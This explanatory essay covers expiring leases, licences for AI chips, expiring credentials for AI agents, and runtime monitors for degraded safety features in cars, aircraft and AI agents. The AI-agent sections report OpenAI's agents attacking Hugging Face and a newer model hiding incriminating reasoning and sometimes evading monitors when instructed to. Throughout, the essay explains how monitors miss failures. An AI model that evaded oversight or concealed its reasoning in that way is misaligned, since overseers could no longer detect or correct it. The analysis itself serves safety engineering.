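With a lease term of zero, the workstation must check with the server every time it uses a file. A very long term saves this traffic, but a holder that crashes can block everyone else until the lease expires. Gray and Cheriton modelled the trade-off with measurements from V, an operating system developed at Stanford. For a file that only one workstation used, a ten-second lease cut the traffic needed to keep copies consistent to 10% of its level at a zero term. Total server traffic was then only 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired, so a longer term would have saved little more. Ten seconds suited the rate at which those workstations read and changed files, so other systems need their own calculation.

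Holder and server also have to agree on when the lease ends. Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's term by the time the grant takes to arrive and by an allowance ε for disagreement between the clocks:

usable term = max(0, granted term − delivery time − ε).

If the holder's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the holder may keep acting after the permission has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only make the holder renew too early. A clock that drifts by 50 parts per million is off by half a millisecond after ten seconds, but by about 4.3 seconds after 24 hours. If both clocks can drift that far in opposite directions, a one-day lease needs an allowance of about 8.6 seconds.

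The scheme assumes that the holder stops when the lease expires. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee does not cover computers that behave arbitrarily. If the holder has a reason to continue, something outside its control has to enforce the end of the lease.

### Operating licences for AI chips

For AI chips, that enforcement could be built into the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date firmware (the software that controls the hardware) and, where the rules require one, a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was.

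*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a firmware update could add to existing chips. The regulator cryptographically signs each licence, a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace the chip's operations). When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is valid, that the identity number matches its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It then records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and counts down as it runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

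Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second. Because the meter counts running time, not calendar time, an owner could stockpile licences and keep running the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that the chip has used its old licences before they grant new ones.

The chip's record of used licences limits how short each licence can be. The more secure place for this record is a set of one-way fuses on the chip, but Petrie estimates that only tens or hundreds may be free. If each licence uses up one fuse, a chip with 100 free fuses and a five-year life would need licences that last about 18 days on average, so the regulator could need more than two weeks to stop it. Alternatively, the chip could generate a request containing random data each time it starts, and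 the regulator could sign that request. This form of challenge-and-answer needs no record of old licences.

Expiry can limit a system instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip would either shut down or run at reduced capacity.

Petrie infers from Nvidia's documentation that the H100 chip already has the most important security features, and estimates that a robust firmware version would take roughly six months to develop. An owner with physical access to the chip might still tamper with the meter or disable the halting mechanism. CNAS estimates that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years. Both estimates come from people who favour the idea, and neither is based on a test against determined attackers.

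The US Congress has moved towards tracking chips rather than switching them off. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Earlier versions of the bill would have directed the Commerce Department to assess additional mechanisms, including a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

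Representative Bill Huizenga then offered a chip security amendment to the House defence bill in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism that verifies whether someone has illegally diverted them. It states that it does not direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". An expiring licence hinders functionality by design, so the text does not call for one, but it does not forbid one.

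One permitted mechanism is a "ping", a signal that a chip exchanges with a trusted server to show its location. If the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the rules may require a report to the Commerce Department after a reasonable time for repairs. A missing ping would therefore start an inquiry, but the chip would keep running.

*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, early December 2026) reported that congressional leaders had cleared the Chip Security Act for the final defence bill, which had yet to pass. The act would, by Eastland's account, require location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called such mandates "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according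 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By the time of Eastland's report, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its location-tracking software. Tracking therefore looks feasible, but an operating licence is harder to build because it has to stop the chip against its owner's will.

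### Expiring credentials for AI agents

A software agent acts on the outside world through credentials, such as the tokens that let it read a mailbox or make a payment. An issuing server can sign a token that states what the agent may do and when the permission ends. The mail or payment service checks the signature and expiry time, and rejects an expired token. This limit is easier to enforce than one on a chip, because the agent doesn't normally control the service.

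The token's lifetime determines how much an agent can do after its supervisor stops renewing the token. An agent that makes one request a second could make up to 3,600 more with a one-hour token, but only 300 with a five-minute token. Shorter lifetimes require more frequent renewals, about 33 a second for 10,000 agents with five-minute tokens. A service that needs to cut off an agent immediately can check with the issuer at every request, which corresponds to Gray and Cheriton's lease term of zero.

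The protection depends on what the issuer checks before renewing a token. If a script renews every token automatically, a valid token shows only that the script is running, just as restarting a watchdog from a background routine shows only that the routine is running. Renewal would be more useful if it depended on checks outside the agent, such as whether its task is still open and whether a monitor has found problems in its recent actions. The agent must not be able to approve its own renewal, and any token it passes to another agent should expire no later than its own. Even then, the token's expiry does not stop an agent that has stolen someone else's credential or undo requests that a service has already accepted.

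### The power to withhold renewal

Whoever issues renewals can shut down every chip that depends on them by withholding them. A server failure, a mistaken rule or government pressure would have the same effect. Petrie sees a benefit in being able to withhold renewals broadly, since regulators could delay licences generally if a frontier AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. But the delay would also stop chips doing unrelated work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that chip security mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities, and a licensing server would be an obvious target.

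CNAS replied that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure "back doors". That addresses spying, but an issuer can refuse to renew a chip's licence without having access to the chip. Later that year, CNAS (2024) acknowledged that some possible designs for such hardware are undesirable.

A better answer is to divide the power among several regulators. Petrie suggests requiring all of them, or a fraction such as two-thirds, to sign each licence, which limits the damage from a stolen signing key. The number of signatures required matters just as much when a regulator withholds one. If all of three regulators must sign, any one of them can stop every chip. If two signatures are enough, it takes two regulators to stop the chips and two stolen keys to forge a licence. The two-of-three rule also makes accidental stops rarer. If each regulator is independently unavailable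 1% of the time, this rule blocks renewals about 0.03% of the time, compared with about 3% when all three must sign. The benefit of dividing the power largely disappears if all three regulators answer to the same government.

Issuers can also grant longer licences or let owners hold a small reserve, so that an outage of a few days stops no chips, but this delays an emergency halt by the same few days. Staggered expiry dates limit the disruption without lengthening the licences. If weekly licences expire evenly across the week, a one-day outage stops about a seventh of the chips and warns the issuer before the rest stop. Letting chips run at reduced capacity after expiry would limit the disruption further, but it would leave smugglers with partly working chips.

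These measures protect owners from accidents and from a single rogue issuer, but not from issuers who agree to withhold renewals, because the licences exist to make that possible. The objection is weak when a company issues credentials to its own agents, which it is already entitled to stop. It is much stronger for chips sold across borders, whose owners would depend on a foreign government for every renewal.

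## Detecting that a safety feature has degraded

A renewable timer detects that a signal has stopped, but a safety feature can degrade while its signal keeps arriving on time. For example, a self-driving car might detect obstacles using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a neural network that identifies vehicles and people in each scan. This feature can fail in four ways, and each needs a different monitor.

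| Condition | Example in the car | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is dead | The LiDAR sends no scans | The age of the newest scan |
| It runs but gives wrong output | The network misses a pedestrian | Agreement with a second source or with later events |
| It runs outside the conditions for which its developers validated it | It is snowing, and the developers tested only in dry weather | Weather, place and speed, or how unusual the input is |
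| The monitor has failed | The program that checks the scans has crashed | The monitor's response to a known fault |

A safety feature that has stopped working entirely is the easiest to detect. A monitor can do this with a timer that each new scan resets. For a LiDAR that makes ten scans a second, a threshold of 0.3 seconds allows for about two lost scans. The monitor should also compare each scan with the previous one. Noise always makes real scans differ slightly, so two identical scans suggest that a frozen sensor is resending old data.

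### The model case: satellite navigation

Wrong output is harder to detect because the monitor needs independent evidence of the right answer. In aviation, a satellite navigation receiver calculates how large its position error could plausibly be and compares that with the largest safe error. It cannot measure the error directly because it would have to know the true position. The figures below apply to a common type of approach in which satellites guide an aircraft down to about 60 metres above the runway.

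| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest position error that is safe for the manoeuvre | 35 metres vertically |
| Integrity risk | The largest acceptable probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning | 2 in 10 million per approach |
| Time to alert | The longest acceptable delay between a dangerous error and the warning | 6 seconds |
| Protection level | The receiver's current upper bound on its error, at a confidence that fits the integrity risk | Recalculated continuously |

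The receiver first estimates the uncertainty in its distance to each satellite. It combines these estimates with the satellites' positions in the sky to get σ, the standard deviation of its vertical error. The vertical protection level is 5.33σ, because a normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in 10 million cases. If σ is 4 metres, the protection level is 21 metres and the approach can continue. If the receiver loses some satellites and σ rises to 7 metres, the protection level rises to 37 metres. This exceeds the alert limit, so the pilot can no longer rely on the vertical guidance.

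The trigger can fire even when the real error is only 2 metres, because the receiver can no longer rule out a dangerous error with the required confidence. A missed stop occurs when the real error exceeds the alert limit while the protection level stays below it.

The calculation assumes that the satellites work normally, so the receiver must also check for faulty ones. Four signals are enough to calculate three coordinates and the receiver's clock error. A fifth should agree with the other four, and a sixth lets the receiver identify a faulty satellite and ignore it. Ground stations at known positions also measure the errors and send out warnings.

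In *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Gyagenda and Roth (2023) apply a similar threshold to any robot capability. They calculate a score by dividing the variance that a task permits by the variance of the robot's actual errors, and set it to zero if the actual variance is larger. A robot car that must keep within 4% of the lane's width can therefore fail where one with a 20% tolerance passes. But developers have to measure the actual variance for each task and setting. When the outcome is either success or failure, such as whether a network detects a pedestrian, they calculate the variance from the probability of success.

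### Why learned components can be confidently wrong

Road-vehicle standards separate malfunctions from hazards that arise when parts work as designed but not well enough. Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* that ISO 26262 covers the first and ISO 21448 the second. A neural network that misses a pedestrian usually falls under ISO 21448. Its processor, memory and program all work correctly, so a watchdog detects no fault.

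A wrong output can still pass a plausibility check. In one example, a neural network estimates the angle of an electric motor's rotor from currents and voltages, and outputs the angle's sine and cosine. A monitor could check that the squares of the two numbers add up to 1. That would catch garbled output, but the check would still pass if the rotor were at 90 degrees and the network output the sine and cosine of 30 degrees.

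Most networks also produce a confidence score, but a low score is an unreliable trigger. Training teaches a network to perform well on examples like those it has seen, but doesn't require it to be less confident on unfamiliar ones. An object detector may also produce no score for an object it misses entirely.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested monitors for a LiDAR detector on 6,019 scans from 150 recorded drives. In about 15% of the scans, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Their main measure was the probability that a monitor gives a higher alarm score to a random scan with a miss than to a random scan without one. A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence scored 0.436, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is probably because scans with misses tend to contain more objects,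 and the highest confidence tends to rise with the number of objects.

Sometimes later events reveal the right answer. A car that predicts where other vehicles will go can wait a few seconds and compare its forecast with where they went. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, build a monitor on these prediction errors using CUSUM, a standard method for detecting a change in a stream of data. The monitor keeps a running total

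*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + ln[*g*(*e*ₜ)/*f*(*e*ₜ)]),

where *e*ₜ is the latest error, *f* is the distribution of errors in normal operation and *g* is their distribution after degradation. The logarithm is positive when the error looks more like degradation than normal operation, and the monitor fires when the total reaches a threshold *b*. Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 1 and that degradation raises their mean from 0 to 1. The total then grows by 0.5 per step on average, so a threshold of 5 gives a delay of about ten steps. A single bad forecast rarely sets off the alarm, but a run of slightly bad ones does.

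Guo and Su found that normal errors have a low and a high mode, and that cars switch between them as traffic changes. A threshold that suits a motorway may therefore cause constant false alarms in a city centre, so their version adjusts the threshold to the current mode.

### Leaving the validated conditions

A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, such as the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed. A system may still work outside this domain, but the evidence for its safety no longer applies.

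The domain of permitted conditions can shrink when a component wears out. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, German Aerospace Center, 2024) gives the example of a car whose brakes can produce 3 kilonewtons, while its permitted conditions call for at most 2. If a fault reduces the braking force to 2.3 kilonewtons, nothing needs to change, because the safety argument never relied on the extra force. If the fault reduces it to 1.5, the brakes count as degraded and the permitted conditions have to narrow. Stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration, so a car with a quarter less deceleration than the safety argument assumes has to limit its speed to about 87% of its former maximum to stop in the same distance.

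In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built an operating-condition monitor for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude, which in service would come from navigation sensors, and compares six values with fixed ranges, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of no more than 10 degrees either way. If any value is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it.

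Rules like these are easy to inspect and certify, but they cover only what the aircraft can measure. The runway system's domain also required clear daylight and good weather, but the data contained no weather information, so the monitor could not check for fog.

Cars often use learned perception to fill such gaps, which brings back the problem of confident errors. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hands-off driving feature that switches on only when perception software classifies the lane markings and road layout as suitable. If the classification is wrong, the driver lets go of the wheel on a road where they still need to steer. The paper recommends cross-checks between different kinds of sensor and a strict rule for switching the feature on.

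### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also check for *out-of-distribution* inputs, which do not resemble the network's training data. Dario and colleagues use a simple version of this check for the runway images. During development, they measure the brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges in every training image, and record the range that contains nearly all the values for each property. In operation, the monitor measures the same four properties in each new image and rejects the image if any is outside its range.

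The network can be right about an unfamiliar image and still fail on a familiar one, so Dario and colleagues add a monitor that checks for signs of error inside the network. They collect the values in one of its last layers whenever it correctly finds a runway in training, sort these values into groups and draw a box around each group. If the layer's values later fall outside all the boxes, the monitor rejects the network's answer.

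All three monitors were tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. The network made an error on about 20% of the images. The table converts the monitors' results into shares of the network's wrong answers and of its correct answers.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
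| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors catch more than twice as many errors as any one alone, but they still miss half of the errors and reject two in five correct answers. Some of those rejections are justified because the aircraft is outside its permitted position, even if the network happens to find the runway. The test treated every image separately, so it did not measure how long the monitors take to detect a lasting fault.

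### Two tests on driving systems

The monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues propose in place of confidence scores also uses activity inside the network. It summarises two of the detector's layers, combines four scans spanning 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector has just missed something. It scored 0.704 on their measure, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one scan at a time. When they set it to catch half of the scans with misses, it also flagged 24% of the scans without any. It flagged 50% of the scans without misses when set to catch 80% of those with them, and 76% when set to catch 95%.

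The scans came twice a second, so at the 80% setting the car would get a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds. The final stage of the monitor takes 0.159 milliseconds to run, but Yatbaz and colleagues did not measure the delay from the start of a failure to the alarm. They recommend using the monitor as one source of evidence among several, which seems right, because a car that stopped at every alarm would constantly be stopping for false ones.

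Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, monitor the whole driving system instead of one component. Their monitor reads the messages that pass between perception, prediction, planning and control, and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. They tested it in simulation with Baidu's Apollo driving software, both on motorways where other cars cut in and at crossings without a protected turn. They set the threshold so that about 5% of safe moments would cause an alarm.

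At that setting, the monitor detected 49% of the dangerous moments on the motorway and 65% at the intersection. It raised at least one alarm before each of the 25 motorway collisions and before 98 of the 99 intersection collisions. The median warning was 4.2 seconds on the motorway and 2.8 seconds at the intersection, where a simpler rule based on the time until two vehicles would collide gave only 1.1 seconds. The monitor took about 2.5 milliseconds per calculation.

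These results look much better than those for the LiDAR monitor, but far more than 5% of the safe runs had a false alarm. The published precision implies that at least one alarm went off in 42 of the 50 motorway runs without a collision and in 26 of the 33 safe runs at the intersection. An average motorway run had more than 400 moments at which the monitor could raise an alarm, so even a low false-alarm rate per moment affects most runs. The median warning time of 4.2 seconds is also longer than the three-second window, so at least half of the motorway warnings came while the situation still counted as safe in the study. Some of these may have been false alarms that happened to precede a collision.

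Reported detection delays also need careful interpretation. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitors for robots, defines detection time as the average delay over the failures that a monitor catches. By that definition, a monitor that catches only obvious failures can look faster than one that also catches subtle ones. Choosing a threshold involves weighing missed failures against false alarms.

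### Monitoring AI agents

For AI agents, the wrong output is an action, such as copying data without permission, and the evidence includes the text that a model produces while it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, describes a multi-stage monitor. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). When they flag something suspicious, they pass the case to automated investigators that use progressively more computing power. The investigators check the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

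Checking in stages makes it practical to monitor everything. If each of two stages wrongly passes on 1% of harmless cases, and their mistakes are independent, only one harmless case in 10,000 gets through both. But later stages examine only what the classifiers pass on, so a better investigator cannot recover the dangerous cases the classifiers miss. If each stage recognises 90% of dangerous cases, the two together recognise 81%.

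OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For GPT-6 Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the total computing power used for monitoring is unknown. The announcement included no detection or false-alarm rates. Detection is automatic, but staff have to pause the activity themselves under a 30-minute rule.

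### A safety feature that degraded between versions

Part of this monitoring depends on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Readable reasoning is therefore a safety feature, and it can degrade when a developer replaces one model with the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of Astra, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in Astra's system card.

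The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring. Astra sometimes succeeded, but this does not show that it evades monitoring in ordinary use. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

No runtime timer would catch this kind of degradation, because the reasoning still arrives on time and in the usual form, which resets the timer. Alarm counts can't reliably detect it either. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI interprets this as evidence of better behaviour, and its other tests make that plausible, but a model would also receive fewer flags if its misbehaviour were harder to see.

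To tell the two apart, a developer has to test the monitor on known cases of misbehavior by the old and new versions, and compare the share it catches for each. A fall in that share would activate the trigger before the new version goes into use. OpenAI compared versions, but its overview sets no minimum monitorability for release.

### When the monitor fails too

A monitor is of little use if the fault that degrades the feature also disables the monitor. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Suppose that a feature has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, and that its monitor misses 1% of failures. If the two are independent, the chance of an undetected failure is 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that 5% of the feature's failures also disable the monitor. The chance becomes

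0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00006,

or about six times as high. Making the monitor ten times better at detecting the remaining failures would reduce this by only about 14%. Separating the monitor from the feature helps much more.

A shared power supply is the simplest common cause, since one blown fuse disables both the feature and its alarm. Designers can avoid this by requiring a steady "healthy" signal from the monitor, so that a loss of power stops the system. Shared sensors are harder to handle because the feature and its monitor both keep running. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the runway images, the network made errors on 82% of them. The monitor that reads the network's internal values caught only 6% of these errors, because the noise had distorted those values too. The monitor that measures the image directly rejected every image.

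Even direct measurement has blind spots. With a medium level of one kind of blur, the image monitor caught only 16% of the errors.

Separate sensors reduce this risk but may not remove it. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a Volkswagen with one perception model that uses camera images and another that uses LiDAR. Dirt on the camera's lens should not affect the LiDAR. But if the training data for both models contained only upright people, both might miss a person lying in the road, and their agreement would look like confirmation that the road was clear. The researchers tested a separate anomaly monitor on a scene like this, but the monitor used only camera images, so it shared a sensor with one of the models. After they used the scene to retrain the perception model, the monitor no longer flagged it, which is an improvement only if the model has learned to recognise the person.

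The monitor can also fail on its own. It then raises no alarm, just as when nothing is wrong, so the system may run for months without protection. A self-test can reveal this failure. At regular intervals, a simple separate device feeds the monitor a recorded input with a known fault, such as a blank scan, and checks that the alarm goes off within the permitted time. It also feeds in a normal input to check that the alarm isn't permanently on. If either result is wrong or missing, the device treats the monitor as failed. The test should not disturb the live data, and a loss of power to the device should stop the system, so that the device doesn't need a monitor of its own.

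Loss of the monitor should count as degradation even if the feature it watches still works. The safety argument depends on someone or something noticing when the feature fails, and that can't happen without the monitor. If a car's obstacle monitor has failed, or an aircraft's protection level exceeds its alert limit, the vehicle may still be safe, but there is no longer enough evidence of that to justify continuing. The same applies to an AI agent whose monitoring service goes offline. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not specify whether a run stops when that happens.

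## Setting the threshold between false stops and missed stops

A threshold that rarely causes a false alarm on any one check can still cause frequent false stops over a day's work. A monitor that checks an obstacle detector 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the monitor causes a false stop about every 2.8 hours. Reducing that to one false stop in 1,000 hours would require a chance of about 1 in 36 million per check.

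A higher threshold also takes longer to catch real faults. Suppose a healthy detector's readings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A false-alarm chance of 1 in 100,000 per check then requires a threshold of 4.3 standard deviations, and 1 in 36 million requires 5.4. If a fault raises the mean by two standard deviations, the lower threshold catches it after about 85 checks on average, or 8.5 seconds at ten checks per second. The higher threshold takes about 3,300 checks, or five and a half minutes, during which a car at 15 metres per second travels about 5 kilometres.

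### Persistence rules

A *persistence rule* stops the machine only when at least *m* of the last *n* readings are bad, so a single glitch doesn't trigger it. The threshold for each reading can then be much looser. Suppose a healthy detector gives a bad reading once in 1,000 checks and the rule requires three bad readings out of five. A false alarm starts when a reading is bad and two of the previous four were also bad, which has a probability of about 6 × 0.001³ per check. At 10 checks a second, that is one false stop in about 4,600 hours, even though the detector averages 36 bad readings an hour.

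Requiring three bad readings in a row would cause even fewer false stops, but a degraded feature may still give some good readings, which would reset the count. If 80% of its readings are bad, the three-out-of-five rule triggers a stop within five checks 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the three-in-a-row rule.

These figures assume independent errors, but errors often cluster, as the drone's lost messages did. Low sun that blinds a camera for two seconds spoils 20 readings in a row and triggers the three-out-of-five rule every time. If that happens once an hour, the car has a false stop every hour instead of every 4,600 hours. Preventing these stops requires checking readings over a period longer than the disturbance, which also delays the response to real faults.

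*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that thresholds calibrated on shuffled data produced false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on two real data streams in their original order. Shuffling removes the links between neighbouring readings, but dependence between readings explains only part of the false alarms, because the data also changed over time in ways the detectors were not meant to detect. Recalibrating on data in the original order removed the false alarms but left the detectors with almost no power to find the corruption that the researchers had added.

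A persistence rule can be very slow where delay does little harm. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule in business software for AI agents that start repeatedly on the same record, such as a support ticket. By default, the rule takes full effect only after an agent has started five times within 24 hours on each of at least 25 records, three days running, which adds up to at least 375 starts. Three days may be acceptable because the rule is meant to limit wasted usage charges, but it would be far too long for an agent that was deleting files. Even then, the software only sends warning emails by default, and customers have to select another mode for it to stop the agent from starting.

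### Weighing the costs

How sure a monitor should be before it stops the system depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *c*_f be the cost of a false stop, *c*_m the cost of a missed stop, and *p* the probability that the safety feature has really degraded, given the monitor's readings. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* *c*_m, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) *c*_f. Stopping is cheaper when

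*p* > *c*_f / (*c*_f + *c*_m).

If a missed stop does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one, the system should stop once the probability that a stop is needed reaches about 0.1%. At exactly that threshold, about 999 in 1,000 stops are false, but stopping is still worthwhile under this rule.

Even a threshold of 0.1% can require strong evidence. Suppose only one system in a million has an undetected fault at any given moment. To raise the odds from one in a million to one in a thousand, the monitor needs evidence that is 1,000 times as likely from a faulty system as from a healthy one. If a fault raises the mean reading by two standard deviations, a single reading of about 4.5 standard deviations would be enough.

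The loss assigned to a missed stop should include only the harm that stopping would prevent. An alarm prevents little if a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time. A monitor can also often wait a tenth of a second for another reading, an option the rule omits because it compares only stopping now with never stopping. Waiting makes sense if the new reading could show whether a stop is needed and harm is unlikely to happen first.

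The people who choose the threshold may not bear the consequences of both kinds of error. A robotaxi company loses fares with every false stop, while a missed stop mainly harms passengers and pedestrians, although the company may have to compensate them. Aviation regulators make much of this choice for airlines by setting the acceptable risk, such as 2 in 10 million per approach for satellite guidance.

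After a highest-priority alert about one of OpenAI's own agents, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Requiring a stop when staff are uncertain implies that OpenAI considers a missed stop much worse than an interrupted training run, though it does not say how many times worse.

People who disagree about how bad a missed stop is compared with a false stop can compare the thresholds their estimates imply. Suppose a robotaxi company considers a missed stop 100 times as bad, and residents consider it 10,000 times as bad. Their thresholds are about 1% and 0.01%, so they disagree only about moments when the probability that a stop is needed lies between those values. If the monitor rarely gives such values, the dispute has little practical effect. If it often does, the car could slow down in that range instead of stopping.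 For example, suppose a missed stop is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop. If slowing down unnecessarily is a tenth as bad as a false stop and slowing down prevents 80% of the harm from a missed stop, then slowing down is the best choice between about 0.01% and 0.45%.

The calculation also works backwards, from the threshold to the relative harm of the two errors. A company that stops its cars only when the probability of a fault reaches 5% is treating a missed stop as 19 times as bad as a false one. Regulators and residents can challenge that ratio more easily than a setting in the software.

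All of this requires *p* to be a calibrated probability, which a neural network's confidence score usually isn't. *E-valuator* (2025) points out that even a well-calibrated probability doesn't determine how often the alarm will go off over a long run. Engineers therefore often choose a threshold that keeps the rate of false alarms tolerable.

### Adding up weak evidence

A small but lasting fault may never produce a reading extreme enough to cross a threshold. The *cumulative-sum test*, the CUSUM method that Guo and Su apply to forecasting errors, can still detect it. For a shift in the average reading, the running total is

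*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*.

Here *x*ₜ is the latest reading, scaled so that readings from a healthy system have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift that the engineers want to detect, so *k* is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. While the system is healthy, the sum then loses 0.5 per reading on average and keeps returning to zero.

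An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of readings before an alarm:

*N* ≈ (exp(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) / (2Δ²),

where *b* = *h* + 1.166 and Δ is the mean reading minus *k*. With *h* = 5, Δ is −0.5 for a healthy system, and the formula gives about 938 readings between false alarms. After the shift, Δ is 0.5, and detection takes about 10 readings. With *h* = 10, the numbers are about 141,000 and 20. The table converts them into time at one reading a second.

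| Threshold *h* | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 7 | 2 hours | 14 seconds |
| 10 | 39 hours | 20 seconds |
| 15 | 8 months | 30 seconds |

Each extra unit of *h* makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds only two seconds to the delay. A threshold on single readings offers a much worse tradeoff. To limit false alarms to one every 39 hours, it would have to be about 4.3 standard deviations, and detecting the same shift would take about 40 minutes.

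The single-reading threshold detects large, sudden faults faster than the sum does. If the mean jumps by five standard deviations, the threshold fires on the first reading about three-quarters of the time, while the sum with *h* = 10 needs about three readings. Engineers can run both tests together, but this causes more false alarms than either test alone.

The cumulative sum is very sensitive to errors in the estimate of normal behaviour, because it adds up a small bias just as it would add up a fault. If a healthy system's true mean is 0.25 instead of 0, perhaps because a sensor reads slightly high when warm, the average time between false alarms at *h* = 10 falls from 39 hours to 35 minutes.

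As with the drones, false alarms add up across a fleet, so 100 robots would produce one every 24 minutes at *h* = 10. An operator may find it more useful to limit the chance of any false alarm in a day or a week. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026), which is aimed at monitoring patients' behaviour, uses simulation to set thresholds that keep this chance within a limit over a moving window. In its tests, standard methods were either too cautious or allowed too many false alarms. In the example above, Siegmund's formula implies that limiting one machine to a 5% chance of a false alarm per week requires an *h* of about 14.4, with an average delay of 29 seconds.

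### Tracking a model's error rate

A change in the readings doesn't always make a machine less safe, since a model can still be right about unfamiliar inputs. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore argue that only changes that significantly worsen performance should trigger a warning. They also want operators to be able to check the model continuously without increasing the chance of a false alarm.

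An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not allow this. If someone recalculates it after every new result, it will sooner or later exclude the true error rate by chance. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain the true value together with a chosen probability. A simple version divides the permitted false-alarm probability α among the checks, giving α/(*t*(*t* + 1)) to check number *t*. These shares add up to α, however long the monitoring lasts. If *ê*ₜ is the share of errors in the first *t* results, the true error rate is then at least

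*ê*ₜ − √(ln(*t*(*t* + 1)/α) / 2*t*)

at every check, with a probability of at least 1 − α.

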